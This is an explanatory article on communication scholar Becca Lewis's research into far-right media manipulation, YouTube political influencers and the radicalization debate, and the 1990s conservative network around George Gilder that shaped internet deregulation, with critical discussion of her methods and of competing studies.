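# Becca Lewis on the Silicon Valley tech right and its ideas

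## Who Becca Lewis is and what the early research found

Becca Lewis, who has also published as Rebecca Lewis, is a communication scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies right-wing politics on the internet and in the technology industry. She argues that right-wing ideas have shaped Silicon Valley for decades, and that the support some of its leaders now give Donald Trump has a long history. In an interview for This Is Hell!, *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, Lewis said that the industry's trouble with gender and race, usually explained by a shortage of diversity and by implicit bias, also involved worked-out ideologies that "explicitly reject feminism and racial equality" and hold that powerful individual men should run things. Her claim matters for AI because some of the founders and investors in question now own or finance AI companies and want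 governments to regulate them lightly. If Lewis is right, that position comes partly from an older political program, and a critic who treats it purely as commercial self-interest would miss this.

### From technology journalism to MIT

Lewis has a bachelor's degree in film studies from Columbia University, and The Ink describes her as a "former tech journalist" in *Is the internet inherently illiberal?*. She took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she researched the role of digital media in political campaigns, according to Washington University's speaker page, *Becca Lewis*. She then joined Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. Alice Marwick, a scholar of social media, led the institute's Media Manipulation project, and an author's note to an article the two wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* lists Lewis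 as a research analyst on it.

Lewis wrote two long reports in that job. *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017), written with Marwick, examined how far-right groups got their material into the news. The second, which Lewis wrote alone in 2018, dealt with political influencers on YouTube.

Lewis then did a doctorate in communication at Stanford University, where the Clayman Institute, which studies gender, gave her a dissertation fellowship for 2023–24. In her dissertation she turned from social media to the Reagan years and the beginnings of the commercial internet. Days after submitting it, she talked to The Ink about how right-wing think tanks, activists and their political allies had influenced American communications policy. She received the PhD in September 2024, according to Speaking Out of Place's *‘Genius’ Entrepreneurs, Technofacists, and Phobic Misogynists*, and stayed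 at Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow. The dissertation was still under embargo that November.

In 2025 Lewis moved to MIT, where the Clayman Institute's *Becca Lewis* lists her as the Old Dominion Career Development Assistant Professor in Comparative Media Studies. She is working on her first book, which This Is Hell! described in February 2025 as being about the rise of reactionary politics in Silicon Valley and online. That fall, MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing's *New Faculty Bring Fresh Perspectives to Media, Technology, and Public Life* said she was "embarking on" the book and quoted her calling the process "scary, but exciting". Neither source gave a title, publisher or date for the book.

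### The Sandy Hook case

In 2022, while still a doctoral student, Lewis served as an expert witness against Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster who founded Infowars. *School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences welcomes 14 new faculty* (MIT News) describes the case as a defamation suit by the parents of a Sandy Hook victim, which matches the suit that Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis brought in Austin, Texas. Their six-year-old son, Jesse, was one of 20 children and six adults killed in the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Jones repeatedly told his audience that the shooting was a hoax and that the parents were actors (Casady 2026, *Trial Court’s Post-Verdict Error Triggers Major Reduction in Damages for Alex Jones*).

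Victims' relatives testified that followers of Jones had sent them death and rape threats and harassed them in person. Jones answered that nothing linked him to those acts. A judge had already ruled him liable by default, so the Austin jury only had to set the damages. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that on the last day of testimony, the parents' side confronted Jones with text messages and emails that contradicted his testimony and that his lawyers had apparently sent over by accident. Jones conceded during the trial that the shooting was "100% real".

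The jury awarded the parents $4.1 million in compensation and $45.2 million in punitive damages. On August 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court cut the punitive damages to $1.5 million because state law caps them at $750,000 per plaintiff, and the trial judge had wrongly let the parents add, after the verdict, an allegation that would have lifted the cap. The compensation stands, as does a separate $1.25 billion judgment against Jones in Connecticut, as Vertuno (2026) noted in *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones*.

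### Some political terms

Lewis calls much of what she studies "reactionary". A reactionary opposes feminism, social justice and left-wing politics and wants to restore an earlier social order. A clear example is Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who advocated a return to monarchy while blogging as Mencius Moldbug. A conservative may share many of these dislikes but generally works within existing institutions and does not want to undo the modern order entirely. The mainstream Republicans whom far-right posters mocked as "cuckservatives" for being too soft on immigration were conservatives in this sense. Libertarians care most about limiting government and freeing the market. Marwick and Lewis give the politician Ron Paul as an example.

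Marwick and Lewis use "far right" as a collective name for a loose set of groups that present themselves as rebels against the establishment while promoting racist, anti-feminist and antisemitic ideas. Many people in these groups reject the name. The neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer is an unambiguous example of the far right.

The "tech right" consists of technology founders, investors and writers who openly support right-wing politics. Elon Musk is the best-known member. In American University's *We're All Playing Elon Musk's Game Now*, the communication scholar Adrienne Massanari connects Musk's role in Trump's second administration to a resentment of diversity programs that had been building for years among libertarians in technology. Someone can belong to the tech right without being far right, and people also move between political camps. Yarvin was a libertarian before he decided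 that liberal democracy was incompatible with freedom and the free market.

### How fringe groups got into the news

After the 2016 presidential election, users of the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan boasted that they had "memed" Trump into the White House. Several scholars of internet culture, including Whitney Phillips, Jessica Beyer and Gabriella Coleman, thought this gave far too much credit to a very small number of people. Marwick and Lewis left that dispute open and asked the easier question of how a story travels from an obscure forum to national television.

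The people at the start of the route had little in common. Trolls on 4chan posted racist and sexist material to provoke outsiders, and kept it ambiguous enough that nobody could tell whether they meant it. Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world, brought trolls together with men's rights activists and conservative commentators. Chat logs later showed that a group of 4chan users had engineered the coalition. White nationalists had rebranded themselves as the "alt-right", and reporters liked the novelty, though the ideas were old. Marwick and Lewis also include conspiracy theorists such as Jones, a handful of influencers with large followings, hyper-partisan sites such as Breitbart News, and politicians, above all Trump, who could turn a fringe rumor into news by repeating it.

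Their motives were ideology, money and the wish for status or attention, usually combined. The ideologues believed that the left was winning a culture war and that they had to fight back from the ground up, which now meant online. Others had little or no interest in politics. Teenagers in a Macedonian town who ran fake American news sites said that pro-Trump stories earned more advertising revenue than pro-Clinton ones. Two young men behind a site called LibertyNewsWriters.com made more than $40,000 a month by publishing exaggeration and rumor. Many forum users wanted status among their peers or enjoyed fooling an institution they disliked.

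Much of the technique was ordinary internet collaboration used for propaganda. When an 8chan user posted a wordy flowchart about liberals' inconsistencies, another told him to make it shorter and funny so that readers would absorb it before they could object. Users made dozens of political images, dropped the ones that failed, and intended the milder ones to lead people to more extreme ones. Bots, or automated accounts, added to the volume of posts. During the first presidential debate of 2016, they made up 0.5% of the Twitter users discussing it but produced 20% of the posts.

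Speed also mattered. After four Chicago teenagers filmed themselves torturing a mentally disabled man, the blogger Mike Cernovich and his audience came up with a hashtag blaming Black Lives Matter during a live video stream. Twitter users posted it 480,000 times in 24 hours. The police rejected the connection, but most mainstream reports of the crime mentioned it.

The account centers on "trading up the chain", a technique the marketer Ryan Holiday had described in a 2012 book about getting free publicity for clients. The manipulator plants a juicy story with a small or local outlet that lacks the staff to check it. If the story draws readers there, larger outlets pick it up, some to promote it and some to debunk it. Marwick and Lewis argue that the manipulator gains either way, citing agenda-setting research which found that the amount of coverage a subject receives affects how important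 the public thinks it is. They add that the first version of a story tends to stick, because the accurate version is usually more complicated and duller.

None of this would have worked on a healthier press. In a September 2016 Gallup poll, only 32% of Americans and 14% of Republicans said they trusted the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Local papers had lost their advertising to Google, Facebook and Craigslist, and the chains and private equity firms that bought them cut reporters to save money. The remaining newsrooms could see which articles people clicked on and had to fill a nonstop news cycle, so they took stories straight from social media and often published them before checking them.

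### The White Student Union hoax

One of the four case studies in the 2017 report shows the whole sequence. In November 2015 Andrew Anglin, the founder of The Daily Stormer, told his readers to create Facebook pages for nonexistent "White Student Unions" at universities across the United States and to alert local news outlets to the pages. Anglin said openly that he hoped real groups would follow, though Marwick and Lewis allow that he may just have wanted to trick the press and stir up racial tension on campuses.

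Local outlets quickly ran the story, though some noted that it was unclear whether the groups existed outside Facebook. *USA Today* then covered it without that caution. Soon an anonymous writer on the blogging site Medium exposed the pages as Anglin's work. But by then editors regarded the controversy itself as newsworthy, and *Gawker*, *The Daily Beast* and *The Washington Post* all covered it.

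Anglin now denied any direct involvement in the pages and claimed to be in touch with leaders of real groups. The people running the pages refused to give reporters their names but insisted that they were students. Breitbart and similar sites defended that account. Readers of the right-wing press could therefore believe that White Student Unions were forming across the country and that the mainstream media had smeared them as a hoax.

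No genuine union formed on these campuses as a result. Marwick and Lewis still count the episode as a success for Anglin, who got a lot of free publicity and showed that he could produce outrage on demand. The coverage confirms the publicity, but the other benefits they mention, stronger loyalty among his readers and perhaps some new ones, are guesses without readership figures to support them. Their reasoning also makes it hard to say what a failed manipulation would look like, because if skeptical reports and exposés both help the manipulator, almost any outcome short of silence confirms the theory.

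They were more guarded about the election itself. They wrote that it was impossible to quantify the effect of media manipulation on the result, and argued only that it may have influenced which subjects the press covered and how it treated each candidate. Their closing list of open questions includes the extent of far-right radicalization and whether more people had taken up far-right views during the campaign. The report is best read as a description of actors and methods, based largely on existing scholarship, journalism and the forums' own posts. It offers good evidence that the methods were used, but much less evidence of how they affected the audience.

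### First traces of the later work

The 2017 report discusses Silicon Valley only briefly, but it already covers much of Lewis's later subject. Marwick and Lewis place Yarvin's school, neoreaction, alongside the technology industry's libertarianism and observe that neoreactionary ideas, though fringe, had some currency among powerful people in the industry. They point to a 2013 talk in which Balaji Srinivasan, a Bitcoin entrepreneur with a position at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed building an "opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". They also cite the investor Peter Thiel, who funded Yarvin's company and argued in the book *Zero to One* that a start-up benefits from resembling a monarchy, with one leader holding all the power and bearing the blame for failure.

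A few lines earlier, they quote the essayist M. Ambedkar, who found in the alt-right both a cult of tradition and a faith in technology as a way to restore inequality. Lewis later found the same combination in the conservatives who promoted the internet in the 1990s, though most people would expect the two to conflict.

The report also discussed radicalization, which far-right forums called "red-pilling", after the scene in *The Matrix* in which the hero swallows a red pill and sees the world as it is. Marwick and Lewis describe a gradual process, in which a young man who has used ethnic slurs "ironically" for two or three months may be readier to listen to a serious white supremacist. They thought men who already felt shut out of mainstream culture were most at risk, and suspected that income inequality played some part, but they had no data on who was in these forums.

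Their most recent examples came from YouTube. JonTron, the host of a popular video game show, had defended racist ideas in a live-streamed debate, and PewDiePie, another gaming star, had lost a contract over a prank with an antisemitic sign. White nationalists were speculating that YouTube celebrities who faced a public backlash would look for allies and find them on the far right.

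## Political influencers on YouTube, and whether the algorithm is to blame

After the 2017 report, Lewis turned to YouTube personalities who talk about politics. *Alternative Influence* (2018) describes about 65 of them, on 81 channels, who regularly appeared in one another's videos. She named the group the Alternative Influence Network (AIN) and called its members "political influencers" because they win an audience the way a fashion influencer does, then promote an ideology to it instead of a product. In her account, people radicalize largely because they come to trust these presenters and the guests they introduce. Many journalists at the time blamed YouTube's recommendation algorithm instead, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

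### How Lewis mapped the network

YouTube publishes no data on who appears in a video, so Lewis collected the names by hand, from video titles and sometimes from the videos themselves, for the period from January 1, 2017 to April 1, 2018. She used snowball sampling, noting a channel's guests, then visiting each guest's own channel to note the guests there, and so on. Her diagram links two people if they appeared together in at least one video. She also watched hundreds of hours of the influencers' material.

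The smallest channel, run by a "pro-white" advocate of traditional gender roles, had about 10,000 subscribers, and the talk show host Joe Rogan had about 2.5 million. The network included the psychology professor and best-selling self-help author Jordan Peterson, the conservative pundit Ben Shapiro, and the white nationalist Richard Spencer, who popularized the term "alt-right". James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017 over a memo that gave biological reasons for the company's shortage of women, had no channel but appeared on several. In a radio interview carried by WFAE (2018), Lewis said that some members were liberal on certain social issues. The members shared an opposition to progressive social justice movements and the mainstream media.

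Lewis's snowball sampling biased her results. She found new people through their appearances with people already in her sample, so the network was bound to be connected. She also mapped no comparison group, such as left-wing commentators or gaming channels, so we can't tell whether the 65 political YouTubers were unusually close to one another. Lewis called the data "illustrative, not comprehensive", and said in Vice's *Inside YouTube's Alt Media Ecosystem* that she had left people out because there were so many.

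### How viewers come to trust more extreme hosts

The process begins with the presenter's relationship to the viewer. Established newspapers rely on their reputation and fact-checking, but the influencers treated institutional reputation as a cover for bad work and asked viewers to trust them personally. Tim Pool, a video journalist who had left Vice and Fusion, complained that people who read a bad story see *Washington Post* and never notice who wrote it. Influencers filmed themselves at home, talked for hours and answered viewers' questions. Blaire White, a conservative vlogger, told her audience to "scream at me, harass me" if she fell behind schedule.

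Some of this independence was for show. Dave Rubin, a comedian turned talk show host, had quit a left-leaning network and presented himself as a freethinker, but Learn Liberty supplied many of his guests. Learn Liberty is a project of a libertarian institute that the billionaire Koch family funds heavily.

Influencers also offered viewers an identity as underdogs. Candace Owens launched her channel with a sketch in which her parents accept that she is gay but are dismayed to learn that she is conservative. Damore said that Google discriminated against him for his politics. Paul Joseph Watson of Infowars called conservatism "the new counter-culture" and compared it to the student left of the 1960s and to punk. Lewis considers the comparison misleading because most of these influencers wanted to restore traditional hierarchies of race and gender.

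YouTube search led people to reactionary channels they were not looking for. When Lewis searched for "social justice" in June 2018, the top ten results were all attacks on it from such channels.

Joint appearances then extend a viewer's trust from one presenter to the next. Hosts often introduce their guests as friends, which influences viewers who have watched the host for months. In November 2017 Rubin interviewed Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host who promotes scientific racism, the old claim that science can rank races by inborn ability. Molyneux said that the brains of black and white men were different sizes. Rubin replied "Yeah?" and never challenged the claim. Below the video, Rubin posted links from Molyneux's team and encouraged viewers to do their own research. Anyone who then searched YouTube for "IQ" would have found that five of the top seven results came from members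 of the network. One viewer commented that Molyneux seemed extremely intelligent and not at all controversial, and planned to subscribe to his channel.

Lewis sketches how a viewer might go on from there, first rejecting the mainstream media and "PC culture", then rejecting feminism, then accepting scientific racism, and finally believing that Jews secretly work against white people. She took the sequence from white nationalists' descriptions of their own conversions and did not follow any viewers through it. She says more research is needed to find out how much appearances like Molyneux's radicalize an audience.

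Presenters can radicalize too, and Lewis has better evidence of this because their old videos can still be compared. In her first video, in December 2015, White conceded that some situations favor men. The next month, she told viewers who wanted her to appear with a popular anti-feminist YouTuber to lobby him. A week later, she posted "Feminism Is Pointless". Rubin said that a 2016 interview in which the radio host Larry Elder disputed the existence of systemic racism was both his best moment and his worst. However, a presenter may have held the harsher view all along and waited until it was safe to express it.

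### From Dave Rubin to Millennial Woes

One chain of appearances links Rubin to Colin Robertson, a Scottish white nationalist who broadcasts as Millennial Woes. Rubin, who had more than 750,000 subscribers, calls himself a "classical liberal", meaning he favors small government and individual liberty. His show was a meeting place for the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who said they were having conversations the mainstream ignored.

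Rubin hosted Carl Benjamin, a British vlogger with more than 800,000 subscribers who had become popular by attacking feminists during Gamergate. Benjamin was also a repeat guest on Robertson's channel. A fan of Rubin could discover Benjamin and then Robertson, each time through a video featuring someone they already recognized.

Benjamin did not share Robertson's white nationalism. In January 2018 he argued against scientific racism in a live debate with Spencer that lasted more than four hours. Robertson joined in on Spencer's side. For a while the debate was the top trending live video on YouTube worldwide, and the recording drew another 475,000 views. Many commenters thought Spencer had done well. Yet Benjamin was friendly with Robertson on other occasions and once told him, "We have the same enemies, right?" He added that he would have much less to fear if the alt-right took the place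 of social justice activists.

### What a shared appearance proves

Mark Ledwich, an Australian software engineer, thought that links like these proved very little. Holtvluwer reported in *Does YouTube facilitate right-wing radicalization?* that Ledwich mapped political YouTube himself in response to Lewis. In International Policy Digest's *The Right Wing vs. the Left Wing on YouTube*, Ledwich wrote that Lewis's research "seems to be premised on the blurring of distinctions", because it put mainstream conservatives and Spencer under one extremist label. He pointed out that the path between any two people in a highly connected network is short, so singling out Rubin's path to a white nationalist means little. And if a debate counts as a link, he argued, one could equally conclude that influential people meet their opponents to argue with them.

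Eric Weinstein, who coined the name Intellectual Dark Web, also strongly criticized the report when it came out, according to Quillette's *Is the 'Intellectual Dark Web' Politically Diverse?* (2019). Some of his hostility was toward the institute that published it. In posts collected in The Portal Wiki's *Free Speech*, Weinstein wondered on Christmas Day 2018 whether powerful institutions were quietly planning to treat populist dissent as hate speech, and told his followers to "Watch @datasociety". He admitted he had no information that a meeting to plan this had taken place. Ledwich's objection is more serious because it concerns the method.

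Lewis partly anticipated this objection in the key to her diagram, where she writes that collaborations are sometimes "debates and disagreements" but more often indicate social ties, endorsements and advertisements. She never claimed that everyone in the network held the same beliefs. But she did not count how many appearances were friendly and how many were hostile, so readers have to trust her that friendly ones were more common. The diagram also includes Steven Bonnell, a streamer known as Destiny who built much of his reputation by debating the right from a liberal position.

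Some of the blurring came from how others presented the work. Data & Society's website called the group "an extensive network of far-right influencers", which is wrong about several of them. The Daily Beast's *Inside YouTube’s Far-Right Radicalization Factory* did note that not everyone in the group expressed far-right views.

Ledwich is right about the label, but his argument is much weaker against Lewis's point about trust. Benjamin rejected Robertson's doctrine but still treated him as an ally, and a viewer could see the alliance without noticing the disagreement. The writer in Quillette also disliked such a broad use of "reactionary" but agreed that a new right was forming on YouTube around opposition to identity politics. The writer observed that Rubin supported gay marriage and abortion rights, yet relentlessly attacked Democratic politicians and never Republican ones.

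Ledwich's map cannot settle whether Lewis is right, because her argument was about what happens between people, and he recorded recommendations but not guest appearances. The map does provide useful facts about YouTube's software. He found that left-leaning channels drew more views in 2018, because of television hosts such as John Oliver, and that Rubin's channel received more recommendations from the far right than it sent there.

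### Recommendations or incentives

The algorithm theory became popular after the technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci described in *The New York Times* how YouTube had led her to more and more extreme videos. A former YouTube employee, Guillaume Chaslot, made a similar case. They argued that YouTube wants to keep people watching, and that its software has learned to recommend more extreme videos because they do this. Lewis agreed that the problem was real, but she argued that radicalization on YouTube was also "a fundamentally social problem" and that the network of influencers would still provide a route to the far right if YouTube removed its recommendations.

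Press coverage tended to merge the two explanations. CJR described the recommendation engine as making the influencers' networking worse. Lewis restated the difference in the title of a 2020 essay, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, and developed her ideas about online celebrity in a *Television & New Media* article the same year. In 2024 she was still objecting to technical fixes for social problems.

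She meant "all YouTube" to include the money creators could make. A channel with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year could apply for a share of advertising revenue, and fans could add monthly donations through the website Patreon. Super Chat, introduced in 2017, let viewers pay to have their comments highlighted during a live broadcast. Many paid for shocking comments, hoping the host would read them aloud. Two far-right broadcasts each took in about $4,000 this way, and YouTube kept a cut. The company also sent Watson a plaque when he passed one million subscribers, and he posted a photograph of it captioned "YouTube secretly loves me."

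Later work supports the point about money. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights concluded in *A Platform ‘Weaponized’* (2022) that revenue sharing lets people make a living from misinformation while they stir up partisan hatred. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council found a cluster of right-wing channels that tended to depend on a single personality and have no institution behind them. Presenters without an institution have no salary to fall back on, so they have a strong incentive to keep their audience happy.

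YouTube's customs also matter, and they can lead to harassment without any recommendation from the algorithm. In a 2021 article, Lewis, Marwick and William Clyde Partin examined response videos, in which one creator criticizes another's work. The Social Science Research Council's *Mainstreaming Resentment* cites the article for the observation that right-wing response videos regularly prompt crowds of fans to down-vote the target and post racist abuse.

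Lewis wanted YouTube to review channels when they reached 100,000, one million and ten million subscribers, and to consider whom they hosted and what the guests said. Ledwich called this intolerant and partisan censorship. A link between a host and a guest does not show that they agree, so a reviewer who only counted extremist guests would penalize a host who had invited one in order to refute him. Reviewing what was said would avoid that, but it would require a lot of human judgment.

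The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips also rejected the algorithm theory. In a 2019 working paper quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe It's Not YouTube's Algorithm That Radicalizes People*, they called it "incomplete, and potentially misleading". They suspected it had caught on because it implied an obvious policy solution that flattered the journalists and academics studying the problem. They explained the growth of right-wing YouTube by supply and demand. Supply grew because anyone could start a channel cheaply and earn money from it, which is close to Lewis's view of incentives. But if much of the audience already wanted this material, the influencers had less persuading to do than Lewis suggests.

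### Where viewers went and what YouTube recommended

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) checked whether people moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three groups, using Lewis's report as one of their starting points. Intellectual Dark Web channels discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white nationalist ideas but disowned the label, and alt-right channels promoted those ideas openly. The researchers used another 68 media channels as a comparison. They then traced about six million people through 72 million comments.

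Among people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in 2017 and whom the researchers could still follow, about 12% had commented on an alt-right video by 2018, compared with around 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had started out commenting only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite channels.

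This is good evidence that people moved, but weaker evidence that their beliefs changed, because a single comment was enough to count and some comments must have been hostile. The results also bear on Ledwich's complaint. About 12% of the people who had commented only on alt-lite channels went on to comment on alt-right channels, against about 6% for the Intellectual Dark Web, which is not far from the figure for media channels. Ribeiro and colleagues put Rubin in the Intellectual Dark Web and Benjamin in the alt-lite, so treating them as one network hides a difference between their audiences, although the overlap between those audiences was growing.

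The same team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Only 0.13% of the videos recommended alongside alt-lite videos came from the alt-right, and for the Intellectual Dark Web the share was 0.03%. YouTube also recommended whole channels at the time, and these shares were higher. About 23% of the channels it suggested on Intellectual Dark Web pages were alt-lite, and about 3% of those on alt-lite pages were alt-right. The researchers were not logged in, so they did not see what YouTube would have shown someone with a long history of watching such videos. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, so these figures may not describe the current system.

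To supply the missing history, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts watch the same sequence of videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them all as the same person. One bot then went on copying the user's actual choices, while the others picked from the recommendations by fixed rules. Subtracting the average partisanship of the rule-following bots' videos from that of the copying bot's videos gives an estimate of how much the user's own preferences contributed.

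On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the gap was larger for people who watched a lot of it. For these viewers the algorithm was, if anything, a moderating influence. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the algorithm theory, at least for the system at the time. But the experiment doesn't show where viewers' preferences came from. A viewer who subscribed to Molyneux after seeing him with Rubin would be counted as already preferring such videos, so the result is compatible with both Lewis's account and that of Munger and Phillips.

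People also reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, both of which Chen and colleagues have studied. Neither route requires YouTube to recommend a channel to someone unfamiliar with it, though a subscription can affect what YouTube recommends afterward.

The most recent study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026), deals directly with whether YouTube's producers lead their audiences or follow them. Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how willing they were to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for the year in between. After dropping people with few recorded videos, they compared 52 participants who had become markedly more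 extreme with 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

The group that became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. The channels this group favored used about 40% more angry language than the channels it did not. The favored channels extended beyond Lewis's network, and included CNN, MSNBC and Fox as well as Shapiro's show. About 70% of them were news channels, compared with 34% of the others, and part of the difference in anger may be that news is angrier than entertainment. The anger in the videos the group watched also fell by roughly 30% over the year in which its views hardened, which counts against any theory that people become more extreme as they watch more anger.

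Chandio and Nithyanand then tested whether changes in what channels produced helped predict what people watched a few days later, or the reverse. For the extreme group, production predicted viewing on three of six measures. Viewing predicted production only for anger, where the influence seemed to run in both directions, much as Lewis described with White and her fans. But the researchers ran 24 tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result in each, which makes chance findings more likely. They also acknowledge that prediction does not establish causation.

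A direct test of Lewis's theory would compare what a host's regular viewers believe and watch before and after a friendly interview with someone more extreme. Studies based on comment histories or bots cannot make that comparison. Until someone does, the case that the algorithm is not mainly to blame is considerably stronger than the case that influencers can persuade their viewers.

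## How conservatives of the 1990s shaped the internet, in Lewis's account

One of the YouTube channels Lewis studied was Prager University, which makes videos for people who think schools and the news media are too liberal. Its founder, the radio host Dennis Prager, took many of his ideas from George Gilder, a conservative writer and one of the best-known promoters of Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Gilder is the central figure in Lewis's later historical work. She argues that he, the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and a network of magazines and think tanks saw the internet as a way to restore an older social order, and that they helped make it a lightly regulated commercial medium. While her dissertation was under embargo, she described it at length to Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in an episode that The Nation carried as *The Forgotten Story of How Conservatives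 Shaped the Internet* (Marx 2024).

Marx calls this group "reactionary futurist". Reactionary futurists embrace new technology because they expect it to restore traditional hierarchies of gender, wealth and authority. Other writers apply the term to the present. Jacobin's *Donald Trump’s Reactionary Futurism* (2025) uses it for Trump's second administration, and *The affective politics of reactionary futurism in Silicon Valley* (2025) uses it for technology founders who want start-ups to replace democratic politics.

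Lewis compares Gilder's circle to the Italian futurists, early twentieth-century artists who loved fast cars, rejected women in public life and helped prepare the way for fascism. She adds that the futurists looked back to the Roman Empire, but that describes Mussolini better, since their founding manifesto of 1909 called for destroying museums and libraries.

### George Gilder, from anti-feminism to microchips

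Gilder was a protégé of William F. Buckley, who founded the magazine *National Review* and did much to create the modern conservative movement. In the 1970s he was known mainly for attacking feminism. His book *Sexual Suicide* (1973) warned that a society that stopped putting procreation within marriage first would fail to reproduce itself. Gilder feared that the spread of paid work for women, the birth control pill and no-fault divorce would together make the male breadwinner obsolete. He also blamed welfare for black poverty, claiming that payments to mothers left black fathers with no role in the family. Marx objected that this reverses cause and effect, since welfare was a response to poverty that slavery and racism had caused.

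By the end of the decade Gilder had married and started going to church again, and his books became optimistic. *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) made him a leading advocate of supply-side economics, the theory that cutting taxes and regulation for investors and producers is the best way to make an economy grow. The book's hero was the entrepreneur, who offered a new model of manhood as factory jobs disappeared. Gilder believed that a man who built a business could support a family again, so welfare would become unnecessary and his wife could return to the home.

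Gilder then looked for technologies that would give entrepreneurs more power, first the microchip and then computer networks. In *Life After Television*, which The Wilson Quarterly (1994) quoted in a survey of writing on cyberspace, he predicted that a networked "telecomputer" would encourage individualism and creativity and strengthen democracy and capitalism. He expected the television networks, which he thought spread liberal and feminist ideas, to lose their audience once anyone could broadcast.

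Lewis thinks Gilder pursued a single ideology, though he can look like an opportunist who moved from one fashionable subject to the next. In her reading, he saw the entrepreneur as the solution to the problem he had described in *Sexual Suicide*, and the microchip as the entrepreneur's weapon against the institutions he blamed for it. Daub and Donegan, in *George Gilder and the Birth of Right-Wing Silicon Valley*, also stress that he remained anti-feminist when he changed subjects. In her interview with Speaking Out of Place, Lewis described the ideal as "the streamlined capitalism of male genius", free of the messiness of women's bodies.

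This is a convincing reading of Gilder, though he also had money at stake. He sold a newsletter on technology companies, and so many readers bought the shares he recommended that investors spoke of a "Gilder effect". He could have been sincere and still have known what would sell. It is harder to tell how much of the ideology reached his readers, because someone could buy a fiber-optic stock on his advice without sharing, or even knowing, his opinions about marriage.

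### The magazines and the Progress and Freedom Foundation

Conservatives had complained of liberal bias in the press since at least the 1950s and had set up their own outlets in response. Lewis told The Ink that the organizations she studied were part of a boom that followed the Powell memo, a 1971 paper in which the lawyer Lewis Powell urged American business to organize politically. By the 1990s there were many small right-wing think tanks and magazines, several of which were early users of the web.

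*Forbes ASAP*, a supplement to *Forbes* magazine, gave Gilder his largest audience. Its founder, Steve Forbes, admired Gilder. Forbes had taken over his family's magazine in 1990, and he ran for president in 1996 on a flat tax. The supplement went to about 800,000 subscribers every two months, and almost every issue had a long essay by Gilder on a technology he was excited about. It also promoted founders, including Marc Andreessen of the browser company Netscape, who appeared on its cover in 1995. *Upside*, a Silicon Valley business magazine founded by two young admirers of Buckley, ran several cover stories on Gilder. Most of these publications closed in the early 2000s. Gilder's reputation collapsed along with the technology stocks he had recommended, and Lewis thinks this is one reason later histories neglected him.

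The Progress and Freedom Foundation (PFF) was the network's link to Congress. Gilder and Gingrich were both close to this think tank, whose founders wanted it to influence legislation on the internet. Gingrich had been a technology enthusiast for years and had written about moon colonies in the 1980s. He hoped the internet would let patients bypass doctors, whom he considered too sympathetic to people with AIDS. Gilder hoped it would let people bypass the public schools, which he thought too secular.

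In August 1994 the foundation published its best-known document, *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). It divided history into three waves, in which wealth came first from land, then from factories, then from knowledge. The scheme came from the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote the document with Gilder, the technology analyst Esther Dyson and George Keyworth, formerly Ronald Reagan's science adviser. They argued that laws written for the factory age were holding back the knowledge age. They especially disliked the popular phrase "information superhighway", because it suggested a finite physical structure that the government would own, while information can be copied at almost no cost. They preferred to call cyberspace a frontier, and they complained that federal price limits on cable television were close to confiscation.

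These conservatives' central demand, recorded in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, was that the government concentrate on "massively deregulating the fast-growing telecommunications and computing industries". In another passage held by the university, they called for a new civilization "founded in eternal truths of the American Idea".

The manifesto's mixture of new machines and eternal truths fits reactionary futurism, but much of its language is egalitarian. Dyson and colleagues wanted to "empower every person" to explore cyberspace and insisted that ownership of the frontier began with the people. The manifesto is therefore good evidence of a plan to deregulate but much weaker evidence of a plan to restore male authority, for which Lewis has to rely on Gilder's other writing.

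### The alliance with the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The PFF had an unlikely ally in the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free speech and privacy online. Its founders included Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and John Perry Barlow, who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. Lewis's account of them follows the historian Fred Turner, who traced their outlook to the 1960s communes. In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, Turner recalls that many people in the mid-1990s believed the internet would level social hierarchies.

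Gilder's circle wanted the government out of the internet for the opposite reason. They regarded the state as an artificial hierarchy and thought that "natural hierarchies" would emerge once it was gone. Barlow expected an unregulated network to become a community of equals, while Gilder expected the ablest entrepreneurs to rise to the top. They could support the same policy as long as nobody had to decide who was right. A journalist at the time called them "bedfellows of unimaginable strangeness". Barlow said that Gingrich's culture was at war with his own but that they did not disagree about the internet.

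Lewis suspects that some of them were closer than they admitted. Barlow was a Republican and former cattle rancher who had worked on one of Dick Cheney's congressional campaigns, and he made the internet sound like a wilderness for rugged men to settle. Some personnel overlapped too, since Dyson became chair of the EFF in 1995.

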